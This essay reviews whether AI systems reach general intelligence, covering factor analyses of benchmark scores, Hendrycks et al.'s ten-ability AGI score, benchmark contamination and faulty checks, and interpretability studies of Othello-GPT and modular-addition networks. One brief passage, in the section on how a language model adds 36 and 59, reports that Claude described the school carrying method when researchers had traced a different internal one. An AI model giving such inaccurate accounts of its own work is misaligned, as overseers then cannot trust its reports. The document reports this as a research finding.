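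Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought brains and today's AI models both come close to this. He also found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone the 747.

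Hassabis is right that failing to be universal doesn't make people narrow. When people call someone's intelligence general, they don't mean that the person could learn any of $10^{308}$ arbitrary rules. But LeCun's argument does show that the ordinary meaning of "general" depends on a choice of problems. It means general across the problems that people meet or care about, and a different species might choose different ones.

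In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question Chen and colleagues ask rather than to their answer. He regards human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so machines may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Chen and colleagues can accept this view, since they require only that a system do almost everything people can do, but they still have to say how to count the abilities.

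Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop this objection. They think that AI systems will keep combining superhuman abilities with failures that few people would share, and that no single scale can rank such a mixture without arbitrary choices. Suppose, with invented scores, that a person and a machine take three tests:

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
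| Writing | 70 | 95 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 90 |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | 85 | 20 |
| Average, equal weights | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Average, mathematics counted twice | 63.8 | 73.8 |
| Average, objects counted twice | 72.5 | 56.3 |

Whether the machine is at, above or below human level depends on how much weight each ability is given. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a single bizarre mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. A high IQ test score doesn't show that a machine has general intelligence either.

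### Clear cases without a sharp edge

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence has no "definitive threshold". There is still a difference between having a lot of it and having almost none. A vague concept has clear cases and borderline ones, with no exact point where it stops applying. A five-year-old is a child and a forty-year-old isn't, and people can use the word "child" perfectly well even though nobody stops being one at a particular second.

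General intelligence is vague in two ways. Nobody can say exactly how much of it is enough, just as nobody can say exactly when childhood ends. People can also disagree about what to count, as in the table of scores. More precise measurement would not remove either kind of vagueness, although a tester can stipulate a cut-off and a set of weights.

Chen and colleagues rely on this feature of vague concepts when they say that paradigm cases anchor the meaning of "sufficient" ability. Searle relies on it too. When critics pointed out that understanding comes in degrees, he agreed that he understood English well, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all, but he needed only the clear cases for his argument. The lack of a sharp boundary therefore helps neither side, since both can point to clear cases and then disagree about whether a language model resembles them.

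The lack of a sharp boundary in behaviour would favour mechanism only if mechanisms had sharper boundaries, and most of those proposed so far don't. A multiplying machine might look up every product, look up the common ones and calculate the rest, or calculate everything. Someone could build a series of machines from the first kind to the last, each storing one product fewer than the one before, and no machine in the series would be the first to calculate "enough" products. Similar questions arise about how much a system's parts must influence one another, or how abstract its internal rules must be.

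### What a sharp line would require

A mechanism could supply a sharper line if generality depended on one capacity that a system either had or lacked. For example, a machine that adds each column separately and cannot carry is right only if no column adds up to more than 9. That is true of 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the machine gets $0.55^2$, or about 30%, of sums of two-digit numbers right, and $0.55^{10}$, or about 0.25%, of sums of ten-digit numbers. If it can also carry, it gets them all right.

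If general intelligence worked like this, researchers could look for the crucial step inside a system and reasonably put the threshold there. The step would also greatly improve performance, so good behavioural tests would usually detect it. Looking inside would help most with systems that performed well without the step, such as a machine that looks up sums in a large table.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines suggests universality as a threshold, since in theory a machine either can imitate every other computer or can't. But an old home computer would also qualify if it had unlimited memory. A crude program that tried one possible rule after another until one fitted the data would roughly qualify too, though it might take longer than the age of the universe to learn anything interesting. To exclude such a program, Hassabis would have to require that a system learn reasonably fast, and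 speed is a matter of degree.

Ross thinks that grasping a definite form is also all-or-nothing, since a person either adds or does something else. But he says that a run of right answers does not always reveal this ability, that someone can make a mistake while exercising it, and that no physical description captures it. If he is right, the line is sharp but no test or inspection could locate it. The capacity to create new explanations, which Deutsch proposes, is more promising as a mechanism, but nobody has specified it well enough to look for it.

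There are also reasons to doubt that any such capacity exists. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people are predisposed to perform various specific intellectual operations and don't have one all-purpose mechanism. They point out that seeing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing but may have little in common with solving verbal puzzles. If a single capacity lay behind most of these abilities, systems good at some of them should also be good at the others. Researchers can check this by comparing scores across many tests.

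## Whether benchmark scores measure a general ability

Psychologists have compared scores across tests since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*, to explain the pattern. AI researchers now apply his method to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and treat models as the test-takers.

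### What a general factor is

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly and 0 if they show no such tendency. With many people's scores on several tests, a statistician can find the weighted total that best captures the differences between people, which is called the first principal component. Factor analysis is a closely related method. Researchers call the result of either method a general factor if every test contributes to it.

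The share of the variation that the factor captures shows how nearly one number could replace all the scores. If each pair among $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, that share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The first principal component explains 10% of the variance in scores on ten unrelated tests, and 55% on ten tests that all correlate at 0.5. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for people at 40 to 60%. The regularity is real, since sets of tests that different psychologists designed independently rank people in nearly the same order. It is also useful, since *g* predicts success at school and work.

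Its cause is less clear. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that such correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, independent skills and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share half of their skills, so they correlate at 0.5. A general factor would account for 55% of the variation in ten such tests, well within the range found in people, even though the example includes no general ability. The correlations could also arise because abilities help one another grow. Reading, for example, enlarges a child's vocabulary, which makes further reading easier.

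Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the scores. Spearman and Thomson could agree about every correlation between scores and still disagree about which mental processes produce them. A general factor is calculated from test results, so finding one adds no evidence about mechanism beyond what the results already contained.

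### The same pattern among models

Ilić and Gignac applied the method to language models in 2024 and found a general factor larger than the one usually found in humans. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied the same method to ten widely used benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) applied it to the WILD dataset. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covered creative tasks such as storytelling. Krakauer used tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

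| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | | WILD dataset | almost 70% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

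These figures are only roughly comparable, because the methods differ and a smaller set of tests tends to give a larger share. Some analyses also find more than one factor. The WILD analysis found up to three that were larger than chance would produce. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues also found three, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks.

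The research institute Epoch AI uses a single number for each model, its Capabilities Index. The model behind the index is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the capability of the model, $D$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $a$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Since $C$ is the same for every benchmark, Epoch can compare models that never took the same test. The index assumes a single dimension, so it can't show that there is only one. When Epoch's Greg Burnham looked for another in 2025, he found one that set Anthropic's Claude models apart. They were better at long tasks with tools than their overall level suggested, and worse at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness".

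### Why models' scores rise together

Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic skill rise together because all three increase with age, not because of a "general factor" behind them. Models also tend to improve at everything from one year to the next, as developers use more computing power and data.

The 19 models Krakauer analysed range from Llama 2, released in 2023, to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. To remove the effect of release date, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. One factor still captured 77% of the variation in these differences, so release date explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks.

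Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and found that the dominant factor in a standard analysis appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters. Kearns's alternative statistical model assumes that size influences several separate capabilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor, fitted the data better for its complexity, and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

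Finding that size is a common cause doesn't settle the argument about general intelligence. A larger network might do better at everything because it learns more general rules, or because it has room for more facts and narrow tricks, and either could produce the same correlations.

Shared training data could have a similar effect. Most language models learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "artificial general achievement" because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than an ability to reason about new problems. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses factor analysis to find skills that tasks share, describes its analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

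The grading method may matter too. In *AGC-Bench*, one factor explained 85.5% of the variation in scores on tasks graded by language models, but 73.6% on tasks scored by formula. The gap may arise because the graders rewarded the same models' style in every domain, although the two groups also contained different tasks.

Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised beneath the general factor. In the most recent period he studied, one factor explained only 64% of the variation on four benchmarks, compared with 92% in 2023 and early 2024. But the recent figure comes from only four models, which he accepts are too few to confirm a second factor. He also removed the general factor from the five-benchmark scores, and seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative.

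Much of this second result follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in his factor, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average score. A model that scores above its average on one test must score below it on another. With five tests of equal spread, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though which pairs stay positive may still be informative.

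Factor analysis works on differences between systems, so an ability that every system lacks does not affect the result, and more data would not change this. One factor could capture all the variation among a thousand models even if none of them could remember anything from the day before. A large general factor would therefore be a poor threshold for general intelligence, however well it ranked the models.

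### What makes a test valid

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a narrow starting point for research, but taken as a complete definition it would make it impossible for a test to measure the wrong thing. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) compares this definition with five others. He points out that a person's time for running 100 metres is exact and easy to measure, but nobody would accept it as a definition of intelligence. To prefer one test to another, people need some idea of intelligence that doesn't come from the tests.

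Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained in 1955 how scientists can check a test when they have no direct measure to compare it with. They called an attribute such as anxiety or intelligence a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the intended construct. Researchers check this by predicting how scores should behave if it does. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire, for example, should rise before an operation, fall after a calming treatment and agree with other signs of anxiety, but should not depend much on how well somebody reads. If one of these predictions fails, the questionnaire or the theory of anxiety may be wrong.

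A mathematics benchmark needs the same kind of support. Kearns points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics but care little about its score on particular questions. They may want it to file their taxes or teach their children. Yet researchers have found that paraphrasing an arithmetic problem, or changing the names in it, can shift a model's score considerably. A test of mathematical ability should not depend on such details.

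A test can also understate an ability. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) discusses Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. The test measures reasoning in most people because they see the shapes easily but find it hard to work out the rule. The models' scores on the image version also depended on how well they could perceive the shapes.

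### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to base a threshold on the psychology of testing. It defines an AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To specify the abilities involved, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses of human tests. The theory puts the general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrower abilities below those.

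Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten broad abilities 10 points, and a system that gets all 100 is an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
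| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores depend on specified tasks rather than one fixed dataset. For example, a tester may ask the system to recall an address given earlier that day, sort cards by a rule it must infer from feedback, or say whether the events in a video are physically possible. Other people can use different questions and calculate their own totals.

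Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% applies to GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and not to GPT-6 Astra. Khoja, one of the definition's authors, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The theory of human abilities doesn't determine the weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad human abilities that counts long-term storage and retrieval as one. Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, so long-term memory is worth 20 points out of 100. If long-term memory were one of nine equally weighted abilities, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly objects that the designers use their own discretion in weighting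 abilities, adapting human tests and combining scores. It adds that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it.

The rule for combining scores matters most, because adding them lets a strength in one ability make up for a total lack of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that a severe deficiency in one ability usually impairs a person in general, and it varies how heavily weak abilities count. The geometric mean, a standard alternative to the ordinary average, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero, because it scored zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system with a total of 90% could still be badly impaired by amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

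Hendrycks and colleagues also set a condition on mechanism when they assess memory. A model can appear to remember if its software keeps a long record of earlier conversations and shows it to the model each time. They call this a "capability contortion" and do not accept it as a substitute for real long-term memory, partly because it takes a lot of computation and fails over days or weeks. If the failure is their reason, a longer memory test would reveal it without any rule about how the system should remember. If they would also reject a record that worked perfectly for years, they object to the method itself.

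Another problem is that the ten abilities come from studies of differences between people. Factor analyses of models have found one dominant factor, or three, but not these ten. The list may still be a sensible inventory of what people can do, but a short test of each ability may be less informative about a machine than about a person, since a model may have some of the narrow skills that go together in people without having the others.

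### Measuring breadth instead of intelligence

One way to avoid disputes about a hidden ability is to stop looking for one. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers measure generality instead of intelligence. In their definition, the generality of a model $M$ is its expected performance on tasks drawn from some distribution $Q$:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

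Here $f_M(t)$ is how well the model does on task $t$, from 0 to 1. This does not require a permanent list of important tasks or a real property called intelligence that explains success at them. Dhar and colleagues also compare models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles with those on LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They find that the results differ considerably and take this as a sign that tests of intelligence do not predict usefulness. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because people's preferences also depend on an answer's tone and length.

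Two models can have the same average score even if one solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while the other has scattered successes and failures at every level of difficulty. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty and measure the spread $S_M$ of the resulting curve. Their second definition of generality is $1/S_M$, so a system whose successes cluster among the easier tasks counts as more general.

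This second measure can rate a program as less general than another even though it can do everything the other can and more. Suppose that one program solves every task up to difficulty 1 and another solves every task up to difficulty 4. The formula gives an $S_M^2$ of $1^3/12$ for the weaker program and $4^3/12$ for the stronger one, so the weaker program's generality is about 3.5 and the stronger one's is about 0.43. The measure is useful only alongside another that records how difficult a task the system can handle.

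The first measure is more helpful, but it depends on the choice of $Q$, just as Legg and Hutter's formula depends on its weights. Dhar and colleagues show that a person can measure breadth without believing in general intelligence, but the person must still decide which tasks matter.

### How scores go wrong

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Small differences in scores are often due to luck. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a rival that gets 83 right may be no better.

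The review also found that 27% of benchmarks relied on convenience sampling, using questions that were easy to obtain. For example, questions from an exam that forbids calculators mostly have small, tidy numbers, so they may not show how a model handles awkward ones. The review examined how researchers design and report benchmarks. A badly documented benchmark might still be a good measure, but nobody can tell without the missing information.

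Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that an exam can test understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a concept correctly, for example, can usually apply it too. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, passing the same exam is much weaker evidence of understanding.

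"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models could use concepts they could define. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by sorting examples, producing new ones or editing existing ones. They failed about 40% of the time at producing and editing. When sorting examples, they made a little over half as many errors as they would have by guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

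The result shows that testers can't assume a question works for machines because it works for people. It doesn't show that current models lack understanding, since the models tested are now old and people also recite definitions they can't apply. The remedy is more testing of a different kind. Mancoridis and colleagues found the failures by asking the models to apply definitions.

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified has two further faults. It contains 500 real software problems, and a model solves a problem if its code passes automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the checks for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. It also found that leading models had seen some of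 the problems in training, a fault known as contamination.

Faulty checks make a model look worse than it is, contamination makes it look better, and the two can combine. If the checks accept only the original programmer's repair, a model that remembers that repair will pass, while one that works out an equally good alternative will fail. A higher score may then indicate more memory and less reasoning.

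### Problems that nobody has solved

Contamination can't explain a correct solution to a problem nobody had solved before, because the training data wouldn't contain that solution. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has solved open problems in mathematics. Solving one would also distinguish the model from Block's lookup-table machine, whose programmers had thought of every reply beforehand.

This argument needs a problem that is really unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and a website run by Thomas Bloom records which ones remain open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that the model had found existing papers he had missed. The literature search was useful, but GPT-5 had retrieved the solutions rather than worked them out.

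Even a new proof has several possible explanations. The model may have adapted a known argument from a neighbouring problem, as mathematicians often do, or tried a huge number of combinations until one passed an automatic check. The number of problems attempted also matters. If a system has a 0.5% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, it will solve about five, and an announcement that mentions only those five will make it seem far more reliable than it is. Testers can reduce this distortion by choosing the problems in advance and publishing every failure.

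If a model produces a new proof, it can't have retrieved that proof, which refutes the claim that models only repeat what they have read. The proof is weaker evidence of generality because, as Chollet argued, we can infer less about other abilities from skill at one task in a machine than in a person. GPT-5, for example, scored full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and zero for storing memories.

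### What better tests can repair

Testers can write new questions to avoid contamination, correct faulty checks, report uncertainty and present the same problem in several forms. They can also change the conditions to separate systems that have equal scores. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a study of simulated walking robots in which a simple controller that ignored its sensors was competitive with learned ones on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became unreliable, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. The disturbance revealed a difference in how the controllers worked that the benchmark scores had not shown.

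Testers can partly make up for the differences between people and machines by checking separately in models which tasks predict performance on others. That takes time, and the results may not hold for the next generation of models.

Even with better tests, people will still have to decide which abilities count and how much each should weigh. Anyone who reports a profile instead of a total still has to say what profile is enough. Better tests can make some mechanisms less likely, but they cannot fully satisfy someone who defines intelligence by mechanism.

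Cronbach and Meehl recommended studying how people arrive at their answers as well as their scores, since two people can get the same score by different methods. A psychologist can watch somebody work or ask them to think aloud. With a language model, researchers can also record every internal calculation that leads to an answer, though the record helps only if they can work out what the calculations mean.

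## Whether looking inside a model can identify the mechanism

Psychologists have no record of every calculation in a person's head, so they often infer the process from evidence more detailed than a score. For *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed people pairs of drawings and timed how long they took to recognise that both portrayed the same three-dimensional shape. The time rose linearly with the angle between the two orientations. Recognition was no faster for rotations in the plane of the page than for rotations in depth.

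The obvious explanation is that people turn a mental image at a steady speed until it matches the other drawing. At 60 degrees a second, a difference of 120 degrees would take them a second longer than a difference of 60. Someone who compared the shapes by listing their bends would have no reason to be slower at large angles. Both methods could give the right answers, but only steady rotation predicts the straight line.

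Other explanations also predict the straight line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics thought people compared the shapes piece by piece instead of turning a whole image, and others doubted that the task involved imagery at all. Just and Carpenter, who tracked people's eye movements during a version of the task, proposed another cause for the line. Funt (1983) argued that it follows from the constraints of parallel processing, in which many simple processors work at once. The response times therefore ruled out some processes but did not identify which one people used.

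In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that this problem is general. A theory of mental processing has to specify how the mind represents information and what it does with the representation, and a change to one can make up for a change to the other. Suppose that in one theory, people rotate a mental picture at 60 degrees a second. In another, they store a list of coordinates and recalculate it one degree at a time, taking a sixtieth of a second for each degree. Both theories predict the same answers and response times. Anderson concluded that, without decisive physiological evidence, researchers could not use behaviour to establish whether mental representations are more like pictures or descriptions.

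Researchers have the equivalent of complete physiological evidence about a language model, because they can measure everything that happens inside it, repeat the same run as often as they like, and change any part to see the effect.

### Reading a model's activity and changing it

As a model processes a text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. One method is a linear probe, a small program that learns from labelled examples to detect one property from the activations alone. It calculates

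$$w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights that the probe has learnt and $b$ is a constant. A positive result means that the property is present. With $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, for example, activations of (3, 1) give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe reports the property. Activations of (1, 3) give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it doesn't.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text mentioning it in any of several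 languages. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

To identify a mechanism, researchers need to identify a network's representations and also learn how the network combines and transforms them from one layer to the next, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. A circuit is a set of components that together do a particular job. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off some components and seeing what the network can no longer do.

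Othello-GPT is a good example of the whole procedure. Researchers trained this small model on records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own discs, and a single move can change the colour of several discs. The model learnt to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from its training data.

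Li and colleagues (2023) suspected that the model kept track of the board. Linear probes for "black" and "white" worked badly, but more complex probes identified the contents of each square with as little as 1.7% error. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were almost perfect if they looked for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. When either team altered the model's internal record of the board, the model made moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

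Critics could object that an expert could detect jet streams in a climate model's calculations, even though the model has no variable for them, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple form and uses it to choose moves. The second point is weaker than it seems, because altering the winds in a climate model would also change its forecast. The experiments do establish that Othello-GPT tracks the board instead of matching each game to one in its training data, but they don't settle whether this counts as understanding.

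Cherep and colleagues draw a lesson from animal research: failing to detect a capacity doesn't show that it is absent. The same applies to inspecting a model, because a researcher who had stopped when the first linear probes failed to find "black" and "white" could have concluded that the model had no simple record of the board.

### A network that stopped memorising

Researchers have most clearly distinguished a rule from a list of stored answers in modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on sums in which the count starts again after 113 numbers, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13.

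At first the network memorised its training examples. It soon got all of them right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers found that the network had learnt to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. To add 55 and 71, it in effect turns through 55 steps and then another 71, which takes it once round the circle and on to 13. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

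$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to be added and each $k$ is a speed of rotation. The right answer scores 1 at every speed. At the slowest speed its neighbour, 14, scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore combined five speeds, and only the right answer did well at all of them.

The researchers used ablation to follow this method as it developed during training. At various points, they switched off the rotation circuit to see how well the network did from memory, then switched off everything else to see how well the circuit did alone. The circuit had formed before accuracy on new sums reached its peak. The last improvement came as training removed the memorised answers that were interfering.

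Accuracy on new sums would eventually have shown that the network had learnt more than a list. But that test requires knowing which sums were in the training data, and outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. Ablation can distinguish a rule from memorised answers without that information. In this case it also revealed an ability before the network's answers fully showed it.

### The clock and the pizza

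The result seemed to answer Anderson, at least for one small network. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on the same sums could learn different methods. They called the method of adding rotations the clock. In the other method, the pizza, the network places both numbers on a circle and finds the midpoint of the straight line between them. The direction of this midpoint from the centre indicates the answer, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle.

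The pizza method has a weakness. The midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the circle is the centre, which belongs to every slice. More generally, the farther apart the numbers are, the weaker the signal:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the score for answer $c$. At the slowest speed, $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30 degrees on an ordinary clock face. At a faster speed, $w$ is a multiple of that angle. The following sums all come to 1 o'clock, and each method gives that answer the highest score, but with different strengths.

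| Sum | Clock score for 1 o'clock | Pizza score for 1 o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 + 11 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that add numbers from 0 to 58, with sums wrapping back to 0 after 58. In the first network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers. When they isolated one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. This network got only 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle works poorly for a different set of sums. The second network's scores did not depend on distance in this way, and it got every sum right with three circles.

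The scores served much the same purpose as Shepard and Metzler's response times. Both give more detail than a list of right and wrong answers. The scores are outputs, though most users never see them. A tester who recorded only the final answers of two fully trained networks could not have told them apart.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute how different the networks are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both methods are versions of a single algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. The networks narrow down the answer less exactly. Each group of neurons limits it to numbers that are close together on one circle, and only the right answer fits every group.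 McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network in the same order but store their lists differently.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of neurons together in two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. The supposed clock network contained the same flat disc of points as the pizza network, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each. The researchers conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. This would not explain the difference in the scores, so the two networks may still differ in what they do with the disc.

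Everyone in this dispute had full access to very small networks that do one kind of arithmetic, yet they still disagree, partly about facts and partly about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. Most demands for the right mechanism belong at Marr's algorithmic level, but that level itself contains several levels of detail. A threshold that required a particular algorithm would therefore have to specify how closely a system must match it. The dispute would not affect a threshold that excluded only retrieval, because all parties agree that neither network simply looks up stored answers.

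### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Large language models are harder to study because many mechanisms operate in them at once. Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude 3.5 model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated that the sum was around 92. Other parts worked out how it must end, including one that computed the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, rather than the method they had found.

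The model's mistakes would not easily reveal the method either. A poor estimate could produce 85 or 105, but a pupil who forgot to carry would also answer 85. A tester who already suspected estimation could look for errors of ten in sums that need no carrying, such as 31 + 52. Inspecting the model is useful here because it suggests which behavioural test to run.

Nikankin and colleagues, in "Arithmetic Without Algorithms", also found that language models add by combining simple rules. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "bag of tricks", which makes the method sound worse than it is. An estimate that is always within four of the sum, together with the correct last digit, gives the right answer to every addition problem, including those new to the model. This is nearly as much an algorithm as the school method, though it is less reliable if the estimates get worse as the numbers get longer.

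Other findings are less favourable to the models. In research on syllogisms, a circuit that handled logical form correctly competed with mechanisms that responded to the content. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if it included the premise that all vegetations are institutions. Even Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough once few empty squares remained.

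Researchers have also begun to separate memorised material from general abilities across a whole model. Merullo and colleagues (2025) measured how much the model's average error rose when they slightly changed different parts of its weights. Changing parts that the model uses for many kinds of input should raise the average error a lot, while changing parts that store a single fact should hardly affect it. When the researchers removed the parts with little effect on the average error, the model became worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given.

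This partly answers the question of how much of a system's success depends on material it has already seen. Researchers could test a model, remove the parts that support recitation and see how far the score falls. They would still have to decide how large a fall is acceptable, and removing those parts may damage other abilities too.

### Many explanations for one small network

These studies assume that an explanation describes what the network really does if it passes the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation would pass. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation.

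One network computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A machine can compute this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check whether the first is true without the second, then whether the second is true without the first. These methods give the same answer for all four combinations of inputs but use different intermediate steps.

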